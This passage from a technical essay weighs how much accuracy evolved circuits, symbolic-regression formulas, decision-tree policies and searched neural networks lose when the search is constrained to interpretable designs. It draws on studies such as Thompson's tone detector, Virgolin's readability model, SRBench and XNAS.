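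To meet this requirement, the search needed five chips instead of one and further generations on top of the original 5,000. We can't tell from the success rate of four in five whether the robust circuits used more cells or discriminated less sharply. The requirement may well not have reduced performance by the measure that matters to a user, since the original circuit would have failed outside its ten-degree range anyway. But because it is a requirement on behaviour, a search can enforce it automatically without anyone understanding the circuit.

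In a further experiment, Thompson and Layzell provided a 6 MHz clock signal that the search could use or ignore, and the winning circuit used it. In a digital simulator, the design behaved exactly as it did in real hardware, although nothing in the search had required this. The simulation also showed many brief signals that a human designer would normally avoid. According to Gordon and Bentley, Thompson took this to mean that the search had found a circuit that obeys the digital abstraction but lies outside the range of digital designs that people explore.

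This contrasts with the first tone detector, which no simulation could reproduce. A circuit that has to work on five different chips can't rely on the quirks of one, so a demand for robustness plausibly pushes the search towards behaviour that a standard model captures. But the clock could equally explain the result, because it removed the need for an odd way of keeping time. The experiment changed both conditions, so separating their effects would require a run that changed only one. Either way, an engineer with a simulator can predict how this circuit will behave after a modification, which is much of what people want from an interpretable design.

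Designs evolved in simulation can also fail in reality. John Koza's group evolved analogue circuits entirely in simulation, at exactly 27 °C, and Gordon and Bentley report that some could not be built because they relied on impossibly high currents. Adrian Stoica's group had circuits that worked in hardware but not in the simulator. They therefore scored some candidates in each generation on the real device and others in simulation, which favours designs that work in both. This in effect made agreement with a known model part of the fitness function.

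### Compact circuits that people can read

Some evolved circuits are unconventional but easy to follow. Julian Miller and colleagues evolved small circuits for adding and multiplying from ordinary logic gates only, with no loops allowed. The gates included the multiplexer, which passes on one of two inputs depending on a third. Textbook methods for simplifying logic work mainly with AND, OR and NOT, so they tend to miss designs that use multiplexers well.

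To add three bits a, b and c, a circuit must produce a sum bit and a carry bit. A common textbook version uses five gates: two exclusive-OR gates for the sum, then two ANDs and an OR for the carry. But the carry equals c when a and b differ, and a when they are the same. One multiplexer controlled by the first exclusive-OR gate can therefore produce the carry, reducing the total to three gates. The circuit is smaller because it uses a multiplexer, which the usual method neglects, and it is just as clear.

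Miller's group tried to learn from the circuits they evolved. By comparing evolved one-bit and two-bit adders, they recovered the principle of the ripple adder, which adds one column at a time and passes the carry to the next, as people do on paper. They also evolved two-bit and three-bit multipliers that Gordon and Bentley describe as much more compact than traditional designs. But a lower gate count doesn't always mean a smaller chip, because a multiplexer may take more silicon than an AND gate.

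An image compression project at Japan's Electrotechnical Laboratory kept even more of the conventional design. The researchers left a standard encoder in place and let a genetic algorithm choose only which nearby pixels the encoder uses to predict the next one. Gordon and Bentley report that on average the system compressed two-tone images better than JBIG, the international standard for such images. The evolved part is a list of pixel positions, which anyone can inspect and edit. So a search can outperform an established human design while keeping nearly all of its structure.

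### When rules block the path to a good design

A constraint can also affect how easily a search makes progress. The Electrotechnical Laboratory argued for giving the search larger building blocks, so it would have fewer combinations to try. Thompson objected that with larger blocks, each change to a design has a larger effect. There are then fewer small improvements to build on, and in the extreme case the search is no better than random guessing.

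His tone experiment gives this some support. The 50 circuits had become genetically similar before their fitness began to rise, and under conventional theory a search should stall at that point. Gordon and Bentley attribute the later progress to neutral mutations, which alter a design without altering its score. A population can drift through designs of equal fitness until it reaches one that a single further change can improve. Researchers studying the three-bit multiplier found that forbidding neutral mutations made the search less able to improve.

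Many neutral changes happen in parts of a design that currently do nothing, and penalizing size as a proxy for interpretability deletes those parts. Thompson avoided this problem by letting the search use all 100 cells and cutting the circuit down to 32 afterwards. The results on neutral mutations make it reasonable to infer that a size penalty would have hurt his search.

There is also evidence for the opposite view. When one group evolving pattern-recognition circuits added a preference for small circuits, the circuits did better on patterns the search had not used to score them. This is the estimation effect from the previous section, in hardware. Other work found that starting with short circuit descriptions and letting them grow slowly produced more economical working circuits than faster growth did. Gordon and Bentley note that the results of most studies of how representation affects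 a search depend heavily on the problem, so general conclusions are hard to draw.

Without such a preference, evolved logic can generalise very badly. A three-bit multiplier has six input bits and so only 64 possible inputs. When Miller and Peter Thomson scored candidates on a fixed subset of these, the search did not produce circuits that multiplied correctly on the rest. Drawing a new random subset in every generation didn't help. Unless a user understands why a multiplier will handle untested inputs, they have to test every input to be sure it works. That is easy with six input bits, but 80 bits give 2⁸⁰ cases, and testing them all at a million per second would take longer than the age of the universe.

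### The evolved radio, and designs shaped by fields

Jon Bird and Paul Layzell's "evolved radio" came from another attempt to evolve oscillators. One of their circuits got its score by picking up radio waves from nearby equipment instead of generating a signal itself, so the search had exploited a fault in its scoring. The circuit was useless as an oscillator because it would go silent when someone switched off the equipment. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) reports that even the circuits that worked as intended were often impossible to understand when analysed later. They had no reported advantage over a conventional oscillator, so a strange design can't be assumed to perform better.

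In the same article, Jason Lohn, who worked on evolvable systems at NASA's Ames Research Center, notes that several algorithms have produced designs that other inventors had already patented. Human engineers could reach at least those designs. Salon doesn't give the proportion, so we can't tell how typical they are.

Lohn's field includes the antenna that NASA evolved for its ST5 mission, and Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton has used machine design for wireless chips (published in *Nature Communications* in 2024). Much of the performance of both depends on how electromagnetic fields behave around an irregular metal shape. The equations for this are well established, so an engineer can calculate what a given shape will do and how a proposed change would affect it, even without a short explanation of why the shape works. This makes such designs more predictable than the first tone detector.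 If an irregular shape outperforms a regular one, then restricting designs to regular shapes reduced performance. That result doesn't show that requiring engineers to be able to predict and modify a design would also reduce performance, because the irregular shape may already meet that requirement.

### Comparisons that nobody ran

Thompson's robot experiment comes closest of these cases to the matched comparison that C(B) requires. Thompson evolved a controller on a conventional hardware architecture, with and without the orthodox design constraints. The controller was a finite state machine, a table that gives the next state for each combination of current state and input. It used 32 bits of memory and a few other components to turn sonar signals into motor commands. In the version without the constraints, the search could set which signals were synchronized to the clock.

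The free search produced a mixture of clocked and unclocked signals. Gordon and Bentley say that an ordinary state machine with so few resources could not have produced the resulting behaviour. So the clock rule lowered performance at a fixed size, although a somewhat larger clocked machine might have matched it. The machine's entire memory fits on one line, but the timing of its signals is much harder to follow because it depends on how the robot interacts with its surroundings.

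The same controller shows how difficult a fair comparison can be. Thompson found that it kept working when he introduced faults into individual memory bits, and he suspected that evolution tends to produce this kind of tolerance. He could not test this statistically because there was no easy way to make non-evolved controllers of similar quality for comparison.

C(B) was hard to estimate for the tone detector mainly because the runs took so long. One run with the rules and one without aren't enough, and ten of each, at two weeks per run, would have occupied a single chip for 40 weeks. The published case is one successful run, which came after earlier attempts with a different score had failed. It proves that a 32-cell circuit can do the task without a clock, but we can't estimate from it how often such a search succeeds.

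Selective publication makes this worse. Suppose one free search in 20 finds a remarkable circuit, and researchers write up only that one. A reader who sees just the papers will conclude that free searches nearly always find remarkable circuits. Constrained searches that do slightly better than a standard design are less exciting, so people may never hear of them. The Bell Labs report on temperature sensitivity is valuable partly because it includes the weakness alongside the result.

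## What do evolved formulas and programs lose when they are kept simple?

Evolving a formula takes much less time than evolving one of Thompson's circuits. Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits a table of data, and a run takes minutes or hours on an ordinary processor. Researchers have run thousands of these searches, so we can see how accuracy changes with the length of the formula.

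### Why evolved programs grow

Genetic programming tends to produce longer and longer programs, even when the extra length brings almost no improvement. *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming* (2018) repeats a standard definition of this "bloat" as "program growth without (significant) return in terms of fitness". Longer programs take more time to score and are harder to read.

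Crossover alone can't cause bloat, because on average it inserts as much code as it removes. Selection has to favour longer programs in some way. *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024) cites Tackett's finding that average growth is proportional to selection pressure, and that programs don't bloat when the search doesn't use fitness.

Selection favours long programs partly because most crossovers damage a working program. If a program contains a branch that has no effect, such as one multiplied by zero, a swap inside that branch does no harm. Programs with a lot of inactive code therefore have more children that work as well as they do. Soule tested this explanation on three very different problems and concluded that it definitely contributed to the growth but didn't explain all of it. He attributed the rest to "removal bias". A swap is harmless only if the branch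 it removes lies within the inactive code, which limits how much it can remove, but the branch it inserts can be any size. *Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming* (2013) adds that the same program can be written in more long ways than short ones, so a search that moves among equally fit programs will drift towards long ones.

Deleting inactive code from a finished program does not hurt its performance. Suppressing it during the search is riskier, since neutral mutations helped some of the evolved circuits improve. But code that protects a program from damage makes it harder to improve, because most changes then have no effect. *The Root Causes of Code Growth in Genetic Programming* describes simple changes to selection that eliminated bloat without hurting performance. Eliminating bloat could even improve performance, by a larger factor on harder problems. Limiting size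 may therefore improve the results of a search that would otherwise bloat badly.

### What a size penalty does

The simplest way to limit growth is to cap program length. Many systems enforce the cap by keeping the parent whenever a child is too long. Programs near the cap have more children that exceed it, so the search copies these programs unchanged more often, and they fill the population. A length penalty avoids this by adding c points of error for every symbol.

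Suppose the true relationship is y = x² + 0.1x, and the search scores formulas by their mean squared error at x = 1, 2 and 3. The formula x·x is wrong by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 at these points, so its error is (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09)/3 ≈ 0.047. The full formula has no error, and neither does a bloated version of it.

| Formula | Symbols | Error | Total with c = 0.005 | Total with c = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
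| x·x | 3 | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.107 |
| x·x + 0.1·x | 7 | 0 | 0.035 | 0.140 |
| x·x + 0.1·x + (x − x) | 11 | 0 | 0.055 | 0.220 |

With any positive c, the bloated formula ranks below the full one. The search drops the useful term 0.1·x only when c exceeds 0.047/4, or about 0.012. A much larger c would make the search focus on size and return tiny, useless formulas. The right value depends on the problem, so some systems recalculate it in every generation as the covariance of length and fitness divided by the variance of length. For these three formulas that gives 0.006, so the search keeps the full formula.

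A search can also use length only to break ties between equally accurate formulas, which removes x − x without sacrificing accuracy. Two-objective selection, which scores accuracy and length separately, keeps both x·x and the full formula and discards the bloated one.

### Learning from people which formulas are readable

All these methods treat length as a proxy for interpretability. In *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020) replaced length with a score fitted to people's answers. They recruited 334 respondents through university departments, Reddit and Twitter, and gave each eight multiple-choice questions about randomly generated formulas. Four questions tested whether people could work out a formula's output or recognise its graph. The other four asked how the formula behaved as one variable changed, for example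 whether it was bounded or always defined. Respondents also rated their confidence in each answer.

The researchers grouped formulas that shared four structural features, and multiplied each group's share of correct answers by its average confidence. After dropping groups with fewer than ten answers, they had 73 data points, to which they fitted a linear model:

readability = 79.1 − 0.2ℓ − 0.5n − 3.4f − 4.5g

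Here ℓ is the number of symbols, n is the number of operations, f is the number of operations other than ordinary arithmetic (such as sine), and g is the number of times one of these is applied directly to another. The sum a + b + c + d has seven symbols and three operations, so it scores 76.2. The formula exp(sin(x)) has three symbols but scores lower, at 66.2, because it nests one function inside another. A search that minimises length would select the second formula, although the model scores it as harder to read.

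Virgolin and colleagues then compared two searches, one that minimised error and formula length and one that minimised error and the unreadability predicted by the model. Both used populations of 1,000 for 100 generations, capped formulas at 100 symbols, and ran 50 times on each of five synthetic and eight real problems. Near the accurate end of the Pareto front, minimising predicted unreadability led to significantly lower error on new data than minimising length did for 9 of the 13 problems.

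Part of this gain came from extra length, because the learned score penalises additional arithmetic only lightly. But on a heating-energy dataset, the learned score also did better at equal length, where its seven-symbol formulas had a median error of 0.098, compared with 0.141 for those from the search that minimised length. Virgolin and colleagues think that a score built from several features lets more varied formulas survive, so the search is less likely to settle too early. A team that used only the length-minimising search would overestimate how much a seven-symbol limit increases error.

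### How much accuracy a few symbols buy

Virgolin and colleagues' results show how fast error rises along the front as formulas get shorter. They don't give C(B), the difference between the best designs found without and with the constraint, because the team didn't run a search for accuracy alone. For the searches that used the learned score, the table gives median errors on new data, with the median number of symbols in brackets. Always predicting the average would give an error of about 1.

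| Problem | Near the accurate end | A quarter of the way along | Halfway along |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes (real) | 0.546 (7) | 0.546 (7) | 0.551 (5) |
| Heating energy (real) | 0.085 (13) | 0.087 (11) | 0.098 (7) |
| Airfoil (real) | 0.519 (13) | 0.538 (10) | 0.586 (5) |
| Tower (real) | 0.288 (9) | 0.302 (7) | 0.370 (5) |
| Pagie 1 (synthetic) | 0.190 (16) | 0.231 (12) | 0.392 (8) |

On the diabetes data, formulas of all these lengths predict the outcome poorly from ten measurements on 442 patients, and two more symbols barely help. The heating formulas lose little accuracy when they shrink from 13 symbols to seven. The Tower formulas lose little when cut from nine symbols to seven, but a lot when cut to five. On the Pagie problem, halving the length doubles the error throughout the range.

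A flat curve doesn't prove that the simple formula is good. On Korns 12, another synthetic problem, the curve was flat because the search found no good formula, and the error was about 1 at every length. The diabetes curve might also fall at lengths that this search didn't explore. Zhou and colleagues define a problem's complexity relative to the accuracy that the user wants, so whether a curve counts as flat or steep depends on the user.

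### Sparse models of tabular data

For tables with many columns, the usual accurate models add up hundreds of decision trees, and nobody can read them as a formula. Schneider, Bischl and Thomas (2023), in *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models*, evolved simpler versions of these models. Alongside accuracy, their search minimised three quantities:

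- the share of the available features that the model uses
- the share of feature pairs that interact, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the value of the other
- the share of features whose effect is not monotone, meaning that raising the feature sometimes raises the prediction and sometimes lowers it

The search evolved groups of features, allowed interactions only within a group, and could force a whole group to have monotone effects. The researchers compared it with XGBoost, a standard tree-based method, which they tuned for accuracy alone. They gave each method eight hours on one processor for each of 20 classification tasks and repeated every run ten times. This is close to the matched comparison that C(B) requires.

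The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. On the task "philippine", which has 308 features, the extended version of the paper reports an average AUC of about 0.864 for XGBoost and 0.860 for the best models from the constrained search, a difference of about 0.004. XGBoost used all the features and let all of them interact. On average, the constrained models used 29% of the features and 11% of the interactions, and 26% of the features had non-monotone effects. The researchers report that their best models often came almost as close on the other tasks.

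The loss in performance is small partly because the definition of interpretability is lenient. On average across the runs, the constrained models still used about 89 of the 308 features and 5,200 of the 47,278 possible interactions, too many for anyone to follow by reading the model. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that models with low scores on all three measures can still be complex, though they expect such models to be easier to explain afterwards.

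In 40% of runs, the constrained search found a model that was at least as good as XGBoost's on accuracy and all three sparsity measures, and better on at least one. That figure may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers tested a front of constrained models on the held-out data but only one XGBoost model, which gave the constrained search more chances to succeed by luck.

The starting point of the search also mattered. The researchers normally used quick statistical tests to pick promising features and groups for the first population. On a task with 259 features, starting from random groups instead lowered their overall measure of the trade-offs found from 0.918 to 0.807. With that start, the constraint would have seemed to reduce performance much more than it did.

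### Benchmarks for symbolic regression

Evolved formulas have seemed reasonably accurate for some time. *Symbolic Regression Algorithms with Built-in Linear Regression* (2017) compared three methods with standard models on nine problems and described the gap in accuracy as "not large". In *Where are we now?*, Orzechowski, La Cava and Moore (2018) tested four methods on nearly 100 problems and found that symbolic regression performed strongly against gradient boosting, the family that includes XGBoost, but was among the slowest methods they tried.

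La Cava and others then built SRBench, which became the field's main benchmark. Researchers still use its original set of 122 problems without known formulas, as in *Random Symbolic Boosting* (2026). The benchmark is limited as a measure of how much performance simpler formulas lose, because about half of those problems are variations on one family of artificial functions and each method reports its own measure of complexity in the benchmark's pipeline. *Scaling Up Unbiased Search-based Symbolic Regression* (2025) addressed the second problem by counting the symbols in simplified formulas instead.

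The newest edition addresses both problems. In *Call for Action*, Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues (2025) counted symbols in the same way for every method and limited the artificial family to a quarter of the datasets in the track without known formulas. They ran 25 methods 30 times on each of 24 datasets, with up to six hours of tuning and one hour of training on a single core. No method was best on every dataset. On one dataset, another method produced a shorter formula that was nearly as accurate as the best method's.

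Aldeia and colleagues left out datasets on which plain linear regression explained more than 99% of the variance, because these don't separate good methods from bad ones. But a simple formula predicts as well as a complex one on those datasets, so leaving them out makes problems where added complexity doesn't improve accuracy look rarer than they are in practice.

The other 12 datasets come from science, and 10 of them have an established equation to compare with. The table shows some of the formulas that came closest to these equations in length and accuracy. R² is the share of the variance that a formula explains.

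| Law | Symbols | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Hubble (speed and distance of galaxies) | 3 | 0.86 |
| Leavitt (brightness and period of stars) | 3 | 0.97 |
| Kepler (orbits of planets) | 10 | 1.00 |
| Newton (gravity) | 16 | 0.90 |
| Planck (radiation) | 24 | 1.00 |

On almost every dataset, the methods could beat the scientists' equation on length or accuracy but not both. For Hubble's data, the extra accuracy of a longer formula often comes from fitting noise, so keeping the formula short may not reduce accuracy on new data. The Newton formula is long and fairly inaccurate, and it leaves out distance entirely. The real law is short, so the search missed a good short formula, and we shouldn't count that failure as a loss from keeping formulas simple. The benchmark may have made the law harder to find by rescaling every variable to an average of zero, after which a simple product needs extra constants.

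Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SymbolicArena*, tested 15 methods on 50 problems with known formulas, giving each run three hours. They scored accuracy on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 100, both within the range of the training data and outside it. Their score for brevity is 100 when a formula is no longer than the true one, and their recovery score measures how closely it matches the true one. Six of the methods show the range of results:

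| Method | Accuracy within range | Accuracy outside range | Brevity | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iMCTS | 78 | 73 | 80 | 42 |
| PySR | 70 | 66 | 83 | 45 |
| FePySR | 60 | 55 | 90 | 48 |
| SymbolFit | 59 | 48 | 39 | 30 |
| RAG-SR | 49 | 35 | 11 | 21 |
| DSO | 39 | 34 | 80 | 43 |

Across all 15 methods, brevity correlates weakly and positively with accuracy within range (about +0.25), so methods with shorter formulas do not tend to be less accurate. The most accurate method is also one of the briefest. FePySR, which has the shortest formulas, scores 60 on accuracy, while iMCTS scores 78. These scores correspond to typical errors of about 4 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ of the variance, and few real measurements are precise enough for that difference to matter. However, these averages combine problems that a method solved almost perfectly with others that it failed.

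These results favour simplicity partly because every problem has an exact formula as its answer. Error should fall steeply until a formula is long enough to express that answer, and after that, extra symbols shouldn't help. We can't assume the same for house prices or hospital admissions, which may have no exact formula.

### Formulas and trees that control machines

A control policy chooses an action based on what a machine observes. *Discovering Continuous-Time Memory-Based Symbolic Policies using Genetic Programming* (2024) evolved formulas as policies for three standard control problems and compared them with a neural model and, where possible, the optimal controller. Formulas without memory did well but couldn't match the optimal controller in one comparison. Formulas with memory did slightly better. A length limit that left no room for memory could therefore lower performance, even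 if every permitted formula were well tuned.

*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) covers more tasks, using decision trees that imitate neural policies. The trees weren't evolved, so the results measure the performance lost by translating a policy more than the performance lost by constraining a search. Trees with as few as 16 nodes could beat the neural policies on classic control tasks and on the Atari games Asterix, Pong and Space Invaders. With 64 nodes, they matched or beat the neural policies on six of eight Atari games and came close on the other two.

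On simulated robots, the trees matched the neural policies for HalfCheetah and Swimmer but failed to control Walker2d and Hopper. Those last two have to stay upright on one or two legs, and a small error can make them fall, which ends the attempt. HalfCheetah and Swimmer can recover from similar errors. This difference may explain the trees' failures, but the imitation method could also be at fault. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to search directly for good trees on Walker2d and Hopper.

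A short policy can also work in more situations than the neural policy it came from. *Discovering Interpretable Multi-Parameter Control Policies for Evolutionary Algorithms Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained neural networks to adjust the settings of an evolutionary algorithm as it ran. The networks performed well but were tied to particular problems. The researchers studied the networks' choices, wrote a symbolic policy by hand, and tuned its constants automatically. This policy beat all existing baselines on problems of up to 40,000 variables. Because it relied heavily on human analysis, the result doesn't show that an automated search restricted to formulas would have found it.

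### Do people understand short formulas?

These measurements may underestimate how much requiring real interpretability reduces performance, because people do not always understand short formulas. The survey by Virgolin and colleagues partly supports this objection. In their model, nesting one function directly inside another lowers readability as much as adding ten symbols, five of them arithmetic operations, so length is a weak proxy for readability. The learned score is better but still rough, explaining about half of the variation in the survey answers with an average error of 26%.

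The survey also tested a narrow kind of understanding, because the formulas were random and their variables had no meaning. Respondents could calculate an output but couldn't judge whether a formula made sense. The researchers didn't show people the formulas that the two searches later produced. They inspected these themselves and called the ones found with the learned score "arguably more interpretable".

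The formula for Kepler's data in *Call for Action* shows why this matters. With both variables rescaled, it gives a planet's orbital period as

1.98 × tanh(0.66a − 0.56) + 0.78

where a is the planet's distance from the Sun. It has ten symbols, fits the six planets almost perfectly, and scores about 71 on the learned readability scale if tanh counts like sine. But tanh levels off at 1, so the formula never predicts a period more than 2.76 standard deviations above the average, however far away the planet is. Real periods keep growing with distance, in proportion to a^1.5. A physicist would see the problem at once, while someone who only checked the arithmetic could pass every question in the survey and still trust the formula for Neptune.

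*Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) reports that symbolic regression methods often fit noise and produce small, accurate formulas that miss the true equation. An expert can at least detect such an error in a short formula, which would be much harder in a network with thousands of weights. To find out how often people detect these errors, researchers would have to give them evolved formulas with meaningful variables and ask where each formula will fail.

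## How much accuracy do neural networks lose when the search favours understandable ones?

A search can shorten a formula one symbol at a time, and a person can read the result at each step. Neural networks are harder to simplify this way because even a small one contains thousands of learned weights. To make neural architecture search favour understandable networks, researchers therefore need a different proxy for interpretability, and how much accuracy the networks lose depends heavily on that proxy.

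### The XNAS experiment

In *Learning Interpretable Models Through Multi-Objective NAS*, Carmichael, Moon and Jacobs (2021) built XNAS, a search that scores each network on accuracy and on a proxy they call introspectability. XNAS designs a small block, called a cell, and repeats it to make a full image classifier. A cell has six connections, and each carries one of five operations: a 3×3 convolution, a 1×1 convolution, average pooling, a direct copy, or nothing. That gives 5⁶ = 15,625 possible cells. A convolution applies the same few learned weights at every position in the image, while pooling averages neighbouring values.

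The idea behind introspectability is that a network is easier to follow if different classes of image activate different parts of it. For each class c, XNAS averages the activations of every layer over the held-out images of that class, which gives one long list of numbers, Φ(c). It then compares these lists for every pair of classes:

introspectability = average over all pairs (c, k) of [1 − cos(Φ(c), Φ(k))]

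The cosine is 1 when two lists have the same proportions and 0 when no unit is active in both. In a network with only two units, average activations of (3, 1) for cats and (1, 3) for trucks have a cosine of 0.6, so the distance is 0.4. Activations of (3, 1) and (6, 2) have a distance of 0 because their proportions are the same.

The search uses NSGA-II, a standard evolutionary algorithm for problems with several objectives. It starts from 64 random cells and produces new ones by crossover and mutation. The algorithm keeps candidates on the Pareto front first, then those that would be on the front if the first group were removed, and so on. When a group is too large to keep whole, it prefers candidates with few others near them. For comparison, Carmichael and colleagues ran the search for the same number of generations with accuracy as the only objective.

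The searches used three datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10), and photographs in 120 classes shrunk to 16 × 16 pixels (ImageNet-16-120). They ran for 18, 34 and 11 generations respectively, with 64 networks per generation, or about 1,150, 2,200 and 700 networks.

| Dataset | Objectives | Best accuracy | Median accuracy | Highest introspectability | Median introspectability |
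|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | accuracy only | 99.1% | 98.8% | 0.353 | 0.255 |
| MNIST | both | 99.1% | 98.6% | 0.390 | 0.258 |
| CIFAR-10 | accuracy only | 87.7% | 84.3% | 0.328 | 0.077 |
| CIFAR-10 | both | 87.9% | 74.6% | 0.552 | 0.196 |
| ImageNet-16-120 | accuracy only | 47.8% | 44.9% | 0.301 | 0.053 |
| ImageNet-16-120 | both | 47.3% | 39.1% | 0.317 | 0.104 |

(For ImageNet-16-120, the score gives more weight to separating classes with related names, such as two kinds of monkey.)

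The second objective barely changed the best accuracy, which rose by 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and fell by 0.5 on ImageNet-16-120. Both changes are small enough to be chance, and the table doesn't include the spread across repeated searches. Even with 10,000 held-out images, the standard error is about 0.3 points for an accuracy near 88% and 0.5 for one near 47%. The median accuracy fell much more, by 9.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.8 on ImageNet-16-120.

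### Why the best and the median move apart

When accuracy is the only objective, selection pulls the whole population towards accurate networks, so the median ends up close to the best. When introspectability is added as a second objective, NSGA-II spreads the population along the Pareto front, from accurate but entangled networks to introspectable but inaccurate ones. The median is therefore lower because the search is covering the range of trade-offs, as intended. This doesn't matter to a user, who deploys only one network.

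The search also keeps its most accurate network, because no other network can beat it on accuracy, so it is always on the front, however low its introspectability. The 87.9% network may well be one of the least introspectable in its population. Comparing it with the 87.7% network shows that recording a second score did little harm to the search, but it doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by requiring introspectability. To measure that loss, we need the best accuracy among networks that reach some minimum introspectability score.

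We can roughly estimate the average loss from the "hypervolume" that Carmichael and colleagues report. This is the area under the front, calculated by taking the accuracy of the best network at or above each level of introspectability, subtracting the accuracy of random guessing, and adding up the results over all levels. On CIFAR-10 the area is 0.293 and the levels run up to 0.552. Dividing the area by 0.552 gives 0.53, and adding back 0.10 for guessing gives an average accuracy of about 63%, which is 25 points below the 87.7% from the search for accuracy alone. The same calculation gives a loss of about 12 points on ImageNet-16-120 and 0.1 points on MNIST.

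This average weights every minimum score equally, from one that excludes no networks to one that only the most introspectable network can meet. A mild requirement would lower accuracy by much less than 25 points. Still, the loss on photographs is clearly not zero under this proxy, even though the best accuracies suggest that it might be. Carmichael and colleagues also see a clear trade-off in their plots of the fronts, and note that this seems to contradict Rudin's argument. But Rudin's claim is mainly about tables whose features are meaningful, unlike individual pixels.

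The result also depends on how the search pursues introspectability. Carmichael and colleagues added the score to the training objective, so that training would also adjust each network's weights to raise it. When they did this for the networks on the CIFAR-10 front, the highest introspectability rose to 0.654 and the best accuracy was 87.7%. The average accuracy from the hypervolume calculation rose to 65% over this wider range. However, adding the score slowed training by several orders of magnitude. When they used this method from the start without the two-objective search, they had time for far fewer candidates, and the best accuracy was only 85.9%.

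### Does introspectability measure understanding?

Suppose the two-unit network gains a third unit that always outputs 10. The averages for cats and trucks become (3, 1, 10) and (1, 3, 10), and the distance between them falls from 0.4 to 0.04. The score drops by 90%, even though the new unit carries no information and a reader could ignore it. Carmichael and colleagues acknowledge that someone could also raise the score artificially by adding blocks that the network computes and then discards. They found real networks with high introspectability that predicted no better than random guessing.

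Networks with higher introspectability scores were more useful for finding mislabelled images and predicting which classes the network would confuse. Carmichael and colleagues mislabelled 20% of the CIFAR-10 images, then looked for the errors by measuring how far each image's activations were from the average for its labelled class. Among the 20% of images furthest from their class average, the detection rate was about 20% higher for networks with high introspectability than for those with low. The distances between classes correlated with the network's actual confusions at 0.85 for networks with high introspectability and 0.59 for those with low.

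In one case, the distances correctly indicated that a network was mixing up cats and dogs. The researchers then trained it further to separate the two classes. This helped a little, but they concluded that their method was better at finding such faults than at fixing them.

Introspectability helps a person predict which mistakes a network will make, which is part of what interpretability means here. It doesn't explain how the network reaches a decision, and the researchers didn't test whether people understood the networks with high introspectability scores any better. The 25-point accuracy loss on CIFAR-10 comes from separating the classes inside the network. A person might understand the networks at both ends of the front about equally badly.

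### Simple rules for the structure

In *Designing Network Design Spaces* (2020), Ilija Radosavovic and colleagues at Facebook instead restricted the search space to networks whose structure follows simple rules. They sampled hundreds of networks from a very large space, trained each one briefly, and looked at the distribution of errors. Then they added a restriction, such as making every stage of the network use the same settings or making later stages wider, and sampled again. They kept the restriction if the distribution got no worse.

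They ended with a family named RegNet, in which the width of block j roughly follows a straight line:

width = w₀ + w_a × j

The restrictions cut the number of possible networks from about 10¹⁸ to about 3 × 10⁸. EfficientNets are a leading family whose base network came from an automated search. Under comparable training, RegNets beat them except at the smallest sizes. RegNets also ran up to five times faster on graphics processors. The comparison doesn't match search budgets, because B doesn't include the time people spent studying the samples and choosing each new rule.

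In *On Redundancy and Diversity in Cell-based Neural Architecture Search* (2022), Xingchen Wan and colleagues found that large parts of the cells that searches had produced could change with little effect on accuracy. The parts that mattered tended to follow simple patterns, mainly convolutions with a shortcut connection around them. When they drew random cells containing these patterns, the resulting networks matched or beat the best searched ones.

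The XNAS space has a simpler kind of redundancy. Only 6,466 of its 15,625 cells are structurally distinct, because adding a direct copy or removing a connection often produces the same network in another form. A rule that removed the duplicates would save the search some work without excluding any distinct structure.

These findings are good evidence that requiring a simple structure reduces accuracy only slightly, and they fit the earlier argument that a constraint can help when good designs are common in the smaller space. But knowing the RegNet rule doesn't explain why a RegNet classifies a particular photograph as a dog, because that depends on millions of weights that the rule doesn't restrict.

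### Explaining a prediction by example

In *Neural Architecture Search for Explainable Networks* (2023), Li and King claimed that a network found by automated search could explain its predictions and be as accurate as networks that don't explain theirs. Their method, NASXNet, builds on ProtoPNet, an earlier design. The network compares patches of an image with stored patches from the training images, called prototypes, and classifies the image by a weighted sum of the similarities. A user can see, for example, that the network identified a sparrow because its wing resembled the wing in a training photograph. Li and King searched for a new feature extractor, the part of the network that converts an image into features that can be compared with the prototypes.

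| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Bird species | Car models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 93.8% | 74.4% | 81.5% | 90.2% |
| EfficientNet-B6 | 98.0% | 87.2% | 83.3% | 93.1% |
| EfficientNet-B6 with prototypes | 95.9% | 74.9% | 79.3% | 89.0% |
| NASXNet | 97.1% | 75.1% | 82.4% | 91.2% |

The claim holds against ResNet-101, which NASXNet beats on all four datasets. NASXNet trails EfficientNet-B6 by one to two points on three datasets and by 12 points on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs. NASXNet has 30 million weights to EfficientNet-B6's 43 million, so size may account for some of the gap. None of these comparisons gives C(B), because Li and King didn't run the same search without prototypes.

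Li and King attribute the accuracy gap in earlier prototype networks to feature extractors that weren't designed for prototypes. Their search recovers 1.3 to 3.2 points on three of the datasets, but only 0.2 on CIFAR-100. On that dataset, adding prototypes lowered accuracy by 0.7 points for VGG-19, an older network, 5.5 for ResNet-101 and 12.3 for EfficientNet-B6, and every prototype network scored between 69% and 75%. The prototype layer itself seems to limit accuracy there, in which case a better feature extractor won't help much. Another possible reason for the small gain is that NASXNet reused cells that the search had found on CIFAR-10.

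On the other datasets, the networks lose only a little accuracy, but they are still only partly explainable. Li and King concede that the feature extractor is still difficult to understand. A user can see that the network classed two wings as similar, but not whether the match was based on their shape, their colour or the leaves behind them.

### Training with few connections

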